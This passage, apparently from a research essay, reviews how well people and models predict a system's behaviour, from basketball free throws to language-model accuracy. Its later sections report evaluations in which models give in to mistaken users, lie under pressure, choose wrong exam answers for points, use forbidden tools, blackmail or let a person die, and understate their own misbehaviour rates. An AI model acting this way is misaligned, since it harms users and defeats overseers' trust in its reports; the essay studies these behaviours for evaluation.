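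### Basketball players watching free throws

In basketball, skill at a task does seem to have helped people predict how someone else would do at it. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed videos of free throws to ten elite players, ten novices and ten people who watched basketball for a living (five coaches and five sports journalists). Half the shots went in. Each video stopped at one of ten points, and the viewer answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's averages.

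| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right when they gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The players did better even when the video stopped before the ball left the shooter's hand, so they must have been using the shooter's movements. The coaches and journalists had watched about as much basketball as the players, yet they were right no more often than the novices. This suggests the players' advantage came from playing.

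But these players were predicting another person doing what they did themselves. A player who knows from practice how a bad release feels may recognise one in somebody else. Knowing the task therefore also meant knowing something about the system, which was not true for people predicting the network that slid its spaceship along the ground.

A larger study, *The effects of sport expertise and shot results* (Li and Feng, 2020), found much less benefit from skill. It tested 88 men, including 30 college basketball players and 30 students who did no sports training. Viewers had to answer either "made" or "missed". Overall, the groups did not differ significantly. The college players predicted more accurately than the non-athletes only when they could watch until the ball was near the basket (71 percent correct against 59). Across all stopping points, the players were right about more of the made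 shots (69 percent against 60) but did no better on the missed ones (42 against 48). Half the shots went in, so the players averaged 55.5 percent and the non-athletes 54 percent. Much of the players' apparent advantage on made shots came from predicting "made" more often.

Li and Feng suggest that the option to answer "I don't know" explains part of the difference between the two studies, because novices used it more while the outcome was still uncertain. This can't be the whole explanation, as the elite players were also right more often when they did make a prediction. The players in the earlier study were professionals, which may matter. Li and Feng also showed still pictures at six per second instead of video, which may have hidden movement details that the professionals used. But the earlier study had only ten people per group, so its estimate of the players' advantage could be too high.

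### Getting to know one performer

An observer can also study a particular performer without becoming better at the task. In *Shared Mechanisms in the Estimation of Self-Generated Actions*, Ikegami and Ganesh (2017) had 16 expert darts players watch videos of a novice throwing darts. The videos showed the throw but not the dart's flight or where it landed. The experts predicted which of 11 areas of the board each dart would hit, then learned the right answer. Their predictions improved over 120 throws.

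The same experts had been recruited for their skill at darts, but they also got better at predicting how many pins a novice bowler would knock down, so they could learn about a performer from results without being specialists in that sport. Learning to predict the novice darts player made the experts' own throws less accurate, but learning to predict the bowler did not. Ikegami and Ganesh concluded that people use some of the same mental processes to predict other people's actions and to judge their own.

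In a second experiment, the experts got no feedback on their predictions and did not improve. The experimenters had also told them, falsely, that the novice was aiming at various targets rather than always at the centre of the board. Either change could have prevented learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

Feedback on a particular system does not always improve people's predictions of it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked 124 people to predict which objects a neural network would attack in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the network had to attack one of four objects on a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. Participants saw which object it attacked after each prediction, but their predictions showed no sign of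 improving over the 14 decisions.

Participants' accuracy varied by decision. For four decisions, at least 75 percent of the people who received no explanation of the network's choices predicted correctly. For others, where people found the network's choice counterintuitive, accuracy was no higher than the 25 percent expected from guessing. In one of these cases, 77 percent of participants were wrong. Many expected the network to attack an enemy tank because it was weak or threatened a friend, but the network attacked an enemy fort elsewhere. Such low scores suggest that people shared a mistaken idea of what the network would do. This resembles projection, in which people assume that what is easy or hard for them is also easy or hard for another system.

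Participants made these errors even though 78 percent of them had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. Anderson and colleagues did not report whether those players predicted better than the rest. Extra information about the network did not reliably help. Some participants saw saliency maps and bars showing the points the network expected from each option. They described the network's approach better than people who saw neither, but at three decisions they predicted its move least accurately of all the groups. At one of these decisions, a participant who saw no explanation predicted correctly by expecting the network to attack the enemy with the lowest health.

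Fourteen decisions may be too few, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. The darts experts saw 120 attempts at the same throw, while these participants saw a new arrangement of objects each time and had to work out which differences mattered. But people can still struggle when they have a longer record and feedback. In Glasgow and colleagues' baseball experiment, people who saw only the target pictures barely improved, even though they learned the classifier's answer to 60 of them. Feedback helps only if there are stable cues that people can notice, so Kahneman and Klein's first condition matters here as much as the second.

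### Which kind of familiarity helps

When a system performs a task in an unfamiliar way, familiarity with the system is probably more useful for predicting its behaviour than skill at the task. A record of the system's results can correct an observer's assumptions about how it works, if the record is long enough and the new cases resemble the old ones. The elite basketball players' results suggest that skill helps to the extent that the system does the task as the observer would. Skill may do harm if it makes the observer more confident about a system that works differently.

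Even a student who knew only that the network landed successfully 60 percent of the time could have matched or beaten the average score for predicting it. People seem to want this kind of information. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked about 100 people without robotics expertise to judge whether a robot could do household jobs such as moving a can to the refrigerator. Participants felt better informed when they saw success rates or descriptions of past failures, and success rates made the larger difference. However, the study measured whether people felt they had enough information to predict the robot, which, as the pilots in Zurich showed, doesn't mean that they could.

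None of these experiments compares the two kinds of familiarity directly. A new experiment could randomly assign people either to learn to land the spaceship or to watch recordings of many of the network's landings, including their results. Both groups would then predict new landings by the network and by a human pilot. If flying lessons improved predictions only for the human, while the recordings improved them for the network, differences in flying style would probably explain why skill did not help in Zurich. If neither group got better at predicting the network's landings, the more likely explanation would be that the first part of its flight contains too little information about how it will end.

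## Predicting a language model's next answer from its last one

The neural network in the spaceship game did one job, so an observer could watch it do the same thing many times. People ask a language model about subjects as different as tax law, recipes and calculus, and they rarely see many of its answers on any one subject. A user who has seen the model get a history question right may have to decide whether to trust it with chemistry. The user has to predict only whether the next answer will be right, and researchers have measured how people make this prediction.

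### How one answer changes a belief

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) surveyed people online. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered another question and could revise the estimate.

belief change = belief about *x* after seeing the answer to *x*′ − belief about *x* before seeing it

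Someone who goes from 60 to 75 percent has a belief change of 15 points. The change is zero for someone who thinks the two questions are unrelated.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. They took 57 tasks from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks meant to be difficult for language models. In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most pairs changed nobody's belief. They therefore trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change beliefs, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on, so the full set of judgements contains far more revisions than a random sample would.

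The program was BERT, a small language model from 2018. After training on the survey, it predicted whether people would revise their beliefs on 492 new pairs, with an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A baseline given only whether the model had answered *x*′ correctly reached 0.60, and one also given whether both questions came from the same task reached 0.69. People's revisions therefore follow patterns that a program can partly learn from the wording of the questions. The 0.81 may be too high for ordinary pairs, because the researchers took the test pairs from the top and bottom 1 percent of the program's earlier rankings.

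According to BERT's predictions for 10,000 random pairs of questions, people are more likely to change their minds about whether a model can answer one question after seeing it get the other wrong (46 percent) than after seeing it get the other right (32 percent). For example, people probably won't change their minds about whether a model can answer a hard chemistry question if it gets an easy question about colour right, but they are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong. Some participants gave similar reasons. One wrote that the model "had a problem with an easy question", and another that a question was "just math, it should know".

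### How sure a user needs to be

Whether a belief is strong enough to act on depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 unit to a user and a wrong one costs α units. If the user believes that the model has a chance *b* of being right, the expected gain from using it is

*b* − α(1 − *b*)

This is positive when *b* is greater than α/(1 + α), the *deployment threshold*. When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, α is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. When a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, as bad medical advice might, the threshold is 99 percent.

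Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how a stronger model can do worse in practice. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails everything else. Model B answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails single-variable calculus, which students learn first. B is right wherever A is right, so it will score at least as well on any fixed test.

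Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. After trying both models, the user correctly concludes that A can do only arithmetic, and gives it only the ten arithmetic questions. The user wrongly concludes that B can do all mathematics, and gives it all thirty.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Model B | 20 | 10 | 20 − 10α |

B is worth less than A whenever α is greater than 1. At α = 99, the user of B loses 970 units. A user who knew about B's gap would give it only the twenty questions it can answer and gain 20 units. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the same comparison in general terms. A user who knows how reliable an AI is on each task never does worse on average than one who relies on it for everything, because the first user can leave out the tasks where the AI would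 do harm.

### GPT-4 at two thresholds

Vafa and colleagues then measured how well people's beliefs would match the results of eight real models. Instead of asking people about these models, they used BERT to estimate what a person would believe about one question after seeing a model's answer to another. They compared these estimates with the model's actual answers on 500 random pairs of questions. The resulting score, which is 1 if perfect, rises with the person's confidence when the model is right and with their doubt when it is wrong. α sets how much the wrong answers count. The table shows three of the eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, the most capable.

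| Threshold | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 percent threshold and the worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people use them for questions the models can't answer.

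I think the scores support only a weak version of this claim. At the 99 percent threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so a score of 0.379 means that the estimated confidence in GPT-4 on those questions averaged a little over 60 percent. All eight models score between 0.379 and 0.392, so GPT-4's disadvantage is one or two percentage points of misplaced confidence. GPT-4 probably does worse because it gets the earlier question right more often, which raises people's expectations for the next one. The score also averages people's beliefs rather than counting their decisions, and someone who is 60 percent confident in a model would not use it if the threshold were 99 percent.

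GPT-4 may have come first at the 50 percent threshold mainly because it was right more often, so its lead doesn't show that people understood it better. An observer who gives every model a 62 percent chance of being right on every question would score 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.57 on a model that is right 80 percent of the time, and 0.48 on one that is right 40 percent of the time. These are close to the highest and lowest scores in the top row. The figures describe only these eight models, all from 2023 or earlier.

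The survey provides more direct evidence of mistaken predictions. In several cases, people who saw a right answer became more confident about a question that Llama-2 (70B) then got wrong. The model correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which act was clearly wrong when one person had stabbed somebody and another had taken away a son's games for skipping school. It also solved a puzzle about players' positions in a football match, but failed on another with nearly the same wording.

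In a small comparison task, Vafa and colleagues also collected 300 answers to school chemistry and logic questions from 15 people, along with answers from language models. Other participants saw one answer and predicted whether the next would be right, without knowing whether a person or a model was answering. When they were more confident that a person's next answer would be right, it was more often right. This relationship was less clear for the models. Because of the blinding, participants presumably reasoned the same way about both, and that reasoning worked better for predicting people's answers.

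### Expecting a model to find hard what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux proposed projection as an explanation for such mistakes and expressed it as a formula:

difficulty people expect for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). People also assume that an AI, like a student, has a general level of ability in a subject, and they revise their view of it after each result.

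To see why the difficulty of a question matters, suppose that a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students get 90 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones right, while weak students get 75 and 25 percent. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the student is strong after one result:

| Result | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 29% |
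| Fails a hard question | 40% |
| Gets an easy question right | 55% |
| Gets a hard question right | 67% |

We can reasonably expect less of a student who fails an easy question than of one who fails a hard question, and more of a student who answers a hard question correctly than of one who answers an easy question correctly. This reasoning fails for a system whose successes are unrelated to what students find hard.

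Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, OpenAI's chatbot, on 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured each question's difficulty for people by the share of adults in an online sample who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 percent of the questions correctly, more than the average person, but it failed about one in five at every level of difficulty. The difficulty for people explained 0.2 percent of the variation in its results.

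Another 911 people then estimated ChatGPT's chance of correctly answering each of ten of these questions. They first tried to solve each question themselves, so they had a sense of how hard it was. Their estimates averaged 80 percent, very close to ChatGPT's actual accuracy, but they were poor at predicting which questions it would get right. Their estimates ranged from about 90 percent for the easiest questions to 65 percent for the hardest. They were also often too sure, giving ChatGPT a 100 percent chance in 43 percent of their estimates.

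A separate group of 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. Their confidence fell from 85 to 30 percent as difficulty rose, about twice as steeply as for ChatGPT. Much of this difference may arise because people expect ChatGPT to be better at mathematics than most humans, rather than because they project human difficulty onto it less. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the randomly chosen person, confidence fell at nearly the same rate as it did for ChatGPT.

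### What people infer from easy failures and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux tested how people revise their beliefs about ChatGPT by asking participants to estimate its chance of answering a hard question correctly. Participants then saw its result on a very easy or very hard question and estimated again. In the study's regressions, success on a very hard question raised their confidence about 13 points more than success on a very easy one, and failure on a very easy question lowered it about 5 points more than failure on a very hard one. ChatGPT's results didn't justify these differences, because a question's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would answer it correctly.

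Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that the larger effect may have a second cause. Participants always made predictions about a hard question, so a success on another hard question was also a success on a similar one. People may have reasoned directly from one hard question to the next without thinking about general ability. The same tendency would weaken the effect of a failure on an easy question, which may be why that effect was smaller.

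Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that projection is irrational. A user who knows little about how a system works needs some basis for predicting its answers, and how hard people find a task is a familiar one. A user who instead learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the false assumption that the same tasks are hard for people and the system, but would need a longer record of the system's answers. Which approach works better depends on how closely the tasks the system gets wrong match those people find hard.

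### Sixty rounds of experience

If projection is only a starting point, a longer record should correct it. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people, who assigned 60 mathematics questions one at a time to either a person or an AI. Participants saw whether their choice succeeded and earned a small bonus if it did. Half the questions were at grade-school level and half at high-school level. The AI succeeded equally often on both:

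| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school questions | 78% | 66% |
| High-school questions | 23% | 66% |

At the end, participants decided whether people or the AI should answer ten more questions of each kind. The best choice was to give the grade-school questions to people and the high-school questions to the AI. Someone who projects completely will not choose this, because they think an AI that beats people on hard questions must also beat them on easy ones.

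The researchers also varied how they presented the AI. One group used an AI named "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The other group used a "black box" that the instructions described in impersonal language. After 60 rounds, 34 percent of the Morgan group gave the AI both kinds of question, compared with 15 percent of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55 percent made the best choice, compared with 73 percent in the black-box group.

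Projection therefore persisted in some people despite the experience, but most people in both groups learned to divide the work. Dividing the questions correctly gives 14.4 right answers out of 20 on average, and giving them all to the AI gives 13.2, so participants had only a weak incentive to notice the mistake. They also saw results only for the person or AI they had chosen, so anyone who rarely gave the AI easy questions learned little about how it did on them. The managers of the simulated sugar factory likewise learned little about workforces they never tried.

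Participants also had to know which questions people find hard. In an earlier sample of 309 people who did not see the labels "grade school" and "high school", fewer gave everything to the AI when it appeared as a black box, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Many had misjudged which set of questions was harder for people.

### Wrong answers that seem reasonable

People may also project onto a system their own sense of which questions are alike. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a parent's question with a set of prepared questions and displays the human-checked answer to the closest match. Its typical mistake is to give a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on brands of baby food, but it is a much more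 understandable mistake.

In one study, 905 current or expecting parents saw five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. For one group, the useless answers were misunderstandings that other parents had rated as reasonable. The other group saw equally useless answers that seemed unreasonable. Both groups lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy after the failures, but the drop was 80 percent larger in the group that saw the unreasonable ones.

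Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the difference can't reflect how accurate it was. Whether the mistakes were reasonable also affected what parents did. When they could choose a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles, 49 percent chose Dewey after reasonable mistakes and 39 percent after unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second used Dewey. These are only about 15 and 6 people, so the effect on later use is much less certain than the effect on the choice of link.

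### Easy mistakes in a diagram tool

If people draw strong conclusions from easy failures, they should be less willing to use a tool that fails on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this at Microsoft Research with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

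Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, where each success earned $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and those who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects to succeed half the time, and cares only about the average payoff, should bid $0.25.

| Failures in ten diagrams | Average bid | Chance of success that the bid implies |
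|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

The implied chance in the last column, calculated from the bids, falls by only 12 points, although the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell by 40. People may have reacted too little to the record, but they also had to write their own instructions for the tool, and some may have bid low out of caution. The bids are therefore an imperfect measure of what people predicted.

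Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to the average bid, which was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger gap, since easy failures should make a tool seem unpredictable. They suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of mistakes if they can see it clearly. A calculator, for example, is very unlike a person, but people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. The diagrams in this experiment appeared in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to notice.

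This result is more compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux than it may seem. A tool that failed on the easy diagrams also succeeded on the hard ones, and people who project would count those successes in its favour. In the example of the strong and weak students, the chance that the student is strong is 44 percent after an easy failure and a hard success, and the same after a hard failure and an easy success. Someone who projected completely could therefore bid the same in both conditions. The average bid also covers both simple and complex new diagrams, so people who learned that the tool was bad at simple diagrams and good at complex ones could have lowered some bids and raised others without changing the average.

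There were two exceptions. In a questionnaire, easy failures lowered people's expectations of AI more than hard ones did. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures also bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. Those who did so more often showed no such difference. This second finding was exploratory, but it would make sense if people who had heard more about AI already expected it to fail in odd places.

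### Do people predict newer models better?

Since Vafa and colleagues' survey, people have had several years to get used to language models, and the models have changed a great deal. More recent studies test parts of the question, but none repeats the survey with newer models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) comes closest, though it used GPT-4. In that study, 28 people predicted the model's answers to follow-up questions. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without an explanation from the model and 63.4 percent with one. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 82 percent across the different ways the researchers changed the original question, so the average depends heavily on which changes they included.

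In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), many first-time users of AI agents did not know what the agents could do or how much detail to give them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance, so experience may not be enough to correct mistaken expectations.

Language models still fail at some tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models and three people on 85 visual problems, such as counting connected shapes. The people averaged 96.1 percent. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. These figures are from July 2026, and later models may do better. Judging by human standards, a user who had seen either model solve a difficult programming problem would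 have had good reason to expect it to be able to count shapes.

Questions that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight models from the Claude and GPT families on 100 questions that are supposed to be trivial for people, though it did not test any people. All eight models got ten of the questions right every time and never got three others right. At least one category of five similar questions included some of each, so a user who tried only one question from it could have come to trust a model completely or not at all, depending on the question.

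People are not perfectly consistent either. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem changed how accurately both people and language models answered, even when the problem seemed to need the same knowledge. Part of the difficulty of predicting a model's next answer may therefore apply to any system that answers questions, including a person.

How useful human difficulty is as a guide depends on the model and the task. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a model that users can set to reason for a shorter or longer time. They gave it competition mathematics problems and trained a simple program, called a probe, to estimate from the model's internal activity how difficult each problem would be for it. The correlation between these estimates and the problems' difficulty for students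 fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the highest. Some of the decline may come from the probe, whose estimates also became less accurate at the higher settings. Human difficulty was far more informative for this model than it had been for ChatGPT 3.5.

Experts' ratings of difficulty can predict a language model's accuracy better than the model's own confidence does. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments, and experts rated how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on predictions that experts rated as easier and more feasible, but the models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

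## Predicting one language model from its record or from other models

In these studies, language models and statistical formulas make the predictions, not people. Their scores show how much information different sources hold about a model's behaviour, whereas Vafa and colleagues and Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people interpret such information. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar predicted rates rather than single answers, to find out in which situations a model would more often give in to a mistaken user, break a rule or lie.

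The researchers tested nine language models from six companies. They ran three of these both with and without a reasoning step before answering, which makes 12 entries in the results. Each entry was tested on nine evaluations, each covering several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a condition is an exam subject such as law or chemistry. The model answers 20 questions in the subject, and after each correct answer a user insists that a different option is right. The model's rate for that subject is the share of correct answers it abandons, and a predictor has to estimate this rate for every subject. The researchers adjusted their prediction methods on some of the conditions, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the methods once on the remaining conditions.

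### Correlation and the noise ceiling

Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions by correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose a model abandons its correct answers 20 percent of the time in history, 40 percent in chemistry and 60 percent in law. A predictor that gives 5, 10 and 15 percent has a correlation of 1 with these rates, although all three predictions are far too low. One that gives 15, 10 and 5 percent has a correlation of −1. A predictor that gives 10 percent for every subject doesn't distinguish between them, and Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero. A predictor can therefore score well by identifying where a model behaves worse, even if it is wrong about how badly the model behaves overall.

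If the predicted and measured rates both follow bell curves, a correlation of *r* also tells us how often the predictor will correctly pick the condition with the higher rate out of two:

chance of picking correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

By this formula, a correlation of 0.28 means picking correctly about 59 percent of the time, and a correlation of 0.53 means about 68 percent.

Even a perfect predictor would usually score below 1, because the measured rates contain chance errors. If a model's true rate in a subject is 30 percent, a test of 20 questions will typically miss it by about 10 percentage points. The *noise ceiling* is the correlation that someone who knew every true rate would get with the measured ones:

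noise ceiling = √(variance of the true rates / variance of the measured rates)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the true rates of different subjects typically lie 10 points from their mean, and measurement adds errors of another 10 points, the variance of the true rates is 100 and that of the measured rates is 100 + 100 = 200. The ceiling is then √(100/200), or about 0.71. A reader who doesn't know the ceiling might take a score of 0.6 for a mediocre prediction when it is close to the best possible. Blandfort and Pawar left out results with an estimated ceiling below 0.71, as well as models that never misbehaved in any condition of an evaluation, since there was nothing to rank.

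### What each predictor saw

The table shows the average correlation for six ways of predicting a model.

| Predictor | What it had to go on | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model itself | The actual test questions, or the opening of a longer task | 0.24 |
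| Trials on invented scenarios | The model's behaviour in situations written to fit the description | 0.14 |
| Average of other models | Their measured rates in the same conditions | 0.53 |

In the first row, the researchers described a situation and asked the model in how many of 100 such situations it would act in a certain way. In the second, they also gave the model its record, which consisted of its rates in conditions they had set aside. The outside analyst was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which read the same record. On the evaluations where both made predictions, the analyst scored 0.10 higher than the model (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19).

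The analyst may simply have been better at reading records. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had six of the smaller models read one another's records as well as their own. The models scored 0.24 on average when predicting themselves and 0.25 when predicting another model. The useful information was therefore in the record, and a model gained nothing from having produced it.

The last row uses *comparison systems*, which are other systems that someone has already tested under the conditions in question. To predict how often one model gives in to users on law questions, the method averages how often the other models gave in on the same questions. Similarly, an observer could predict the lending office's decisions after a banking crash from the decisions that other lenders made after the same crash. The method scored highest by a wide margin, even though it uses no data from the model it predicts.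 But it can't predict behaviour in a situation that nobody has tested on any model. Blandfort and Pawar treat it as a measure of how much behaviour the models share, not as a target for the other methods.

### What a model's report about itself contains

A model's predictions about itself may be right because they are right about AI models in general. To test this, the researchers gave the models the same questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. These answers predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its answers about itself, with average correlations of 0.28 and 0.24 respectively. The average of the other models' self-predictions did better than either, at 0.35. A model's self-predictions also fitted the behaviour of other models (0.25) nearly as well as its own (0.27).

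Asking the model about itself mainly changed the overall level of the rates it gave. When models had only a description, they gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap between self-reports and behaviour was largest in PropensityBench, which puts the model under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool; self-reports there were on average 42 points below the measured rates.

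Telling the models exactly what the test counted as misbehaviour did not make them more accurate. In the reward-hacking evaluation, an exam openly awards the most points for an option the model believes is wrong. One small Gemini model first estimated that it would choose such options 75 percent of the time on average, but its estimate fell to zero when the instructions described the behaviour as picking the wrong answer for points.

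The largest models were not clearly better than the smaller ones at predicting themselves from a description. Their correlations were 0.02 higher on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its next response, such as the second word, and its accuracy on new prompts rose from 46 to 74 percent. The training hardly improved its ability to predict its rates of behaviour from a description, where the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers suggest that the model already computes something about its next response while reading a prompt, whereas no single prompt leads it to compute how often it behaves in some way across many situations. This is a hypothesis, as they did not examine the models' internal activity. In a separate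 experiment, they trained models directly on their own rates, which improved predictions of the behaviour in the training examples. The training also changed how the models behaved, so part of the record they had learned from was out of date.

### Trying the model on invented scenarios

An observer who can't run the real test might write similar situations and see what the model does. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write 25 scenarios for each condition from a short description. They ran the model under study through each scenario twice, and another model judged whether it misbehaved. This was the most expensive method in the study, and its average correlation with behaviour in the real test was only 0.14. The invented scenarios also provoked less misbehaviour than the real test, so the predicted rates were about 11 points too low on average.

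The correlation in the final test was only 0.11, even when the writer saw some real test items. The researchers had predicted that seeing them would help, as it had in their preliminary data.

Invented scenarios did work well in one evaluation, which puts a model in charge of a company's email and gives it an opportunity to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. Scenarios written from a description alone predicted behaviour with a correlation of 0.56, against 0.30 for the average of other models. When the writer had seen the real prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27. Its scenarios copied the look of an email inbox but seldom recreated the pressures that had led models to cause harm. The models behaved well in nearly all the copies of the scenario in which someone could die, although some had let the person die in up to 85 percent of trials of a real version. According to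 Blandfort and Pawar, the writer that had only the description went straight to the decision the model had to make. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it is based on seven models and 24 conditions. Still, the result shows that a test scenario can closely resemble the real situation but leave out what makes the model misbehave.

### Where other models are a good guide

The average of 0.53 for other models conceals large differences between evaluations:

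| Behaviour | Average of other models | Analyst reading the model's record |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing wrong exam answers for points | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Giving in to a mistaken user | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human agent | 0.38 | 0.22 |
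| Treating applicants differently by age, sex or race | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | 0.30 | Not tested |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | −0.09 | −0.12 |

To estimate how much of a behaviour is peculiar to one model, the researchers combined the correlation with the noise ceiling. If *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling, then

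model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Dividing *r* by *c* estimates what the correlation would be if the model's measured rates had no errors. The square of that estimate is the share of the real differences between conditions that the other models' average accounts for, and the rest is specific to this model. For giving in to a mistaken user, *r* is 0.67. If *c* were 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.67/0.9 = 0.74, and its square would be 0.55. The other models' average would then account for about 55 percent of the real differences between subjects, and the remaining 45 percent would be specific to this model.

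The ceiling can change the conclusion. For accuracy on exam questions, *r* is 0.83, and a calculation that ignored noise would give 1 − 0.83² = 0.31. The study's estimate, which allows for noise, is about 0.04. Language models differ greatly in how many questions they get right, but they do worst in almost the same subjects. One model's results are therefore a good guide to another's weak subjects, even though Dreyfuss and Raux found that people's results were almost no help in predicting which mathematics questions ChatGPT 3.5 would fail.

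The airline test is at the other extreme, with a model-specific share of about 0.97. The model plays a customer-service agent with about 1,300 words of company rules and working tools for changing bookings. A simulated customer asks for something the rules forbid and keeps insisting. Nothing stops the model from making the change, so the outcome depends on the model. The models differed in which requests they gave in to, and studying the others would not have helped an observer predict the next one.

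This estimate is rough. Each correlation in the airline test covers only seven conditions, so it can easily be 0.4 away from its true value by chance. In the preliminary data, the average of other models had a correlation of 0.32 with the model's behaviour in this test, not −0.09. The share also depends on which models are compared, since a close relative of the model would probably behave more like it. Blandfort and Pawar use the shares to rank the evaluations, not as exact quantities.

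A model's own record may not be a good guide even when the model-specific share is high. In the airline test, the analyst who read the record did no better than the average of other models. The model may follow a pattern that a short record of other requests doesn't reveal. An observer could then reliably measure how the model treats one kind of request and still be unable to predict how it will treat another.

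### One number behind sixteen answers

These results are weak, but in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) predicted some models' decisions very well from their answers to other questions. They gave nine models 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, partly played games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify hidden enemies), and social-science experiments whose results the models had to forecast. Each model responded to 16 separate prompts about each case. Three were about how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease, and 13 called for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

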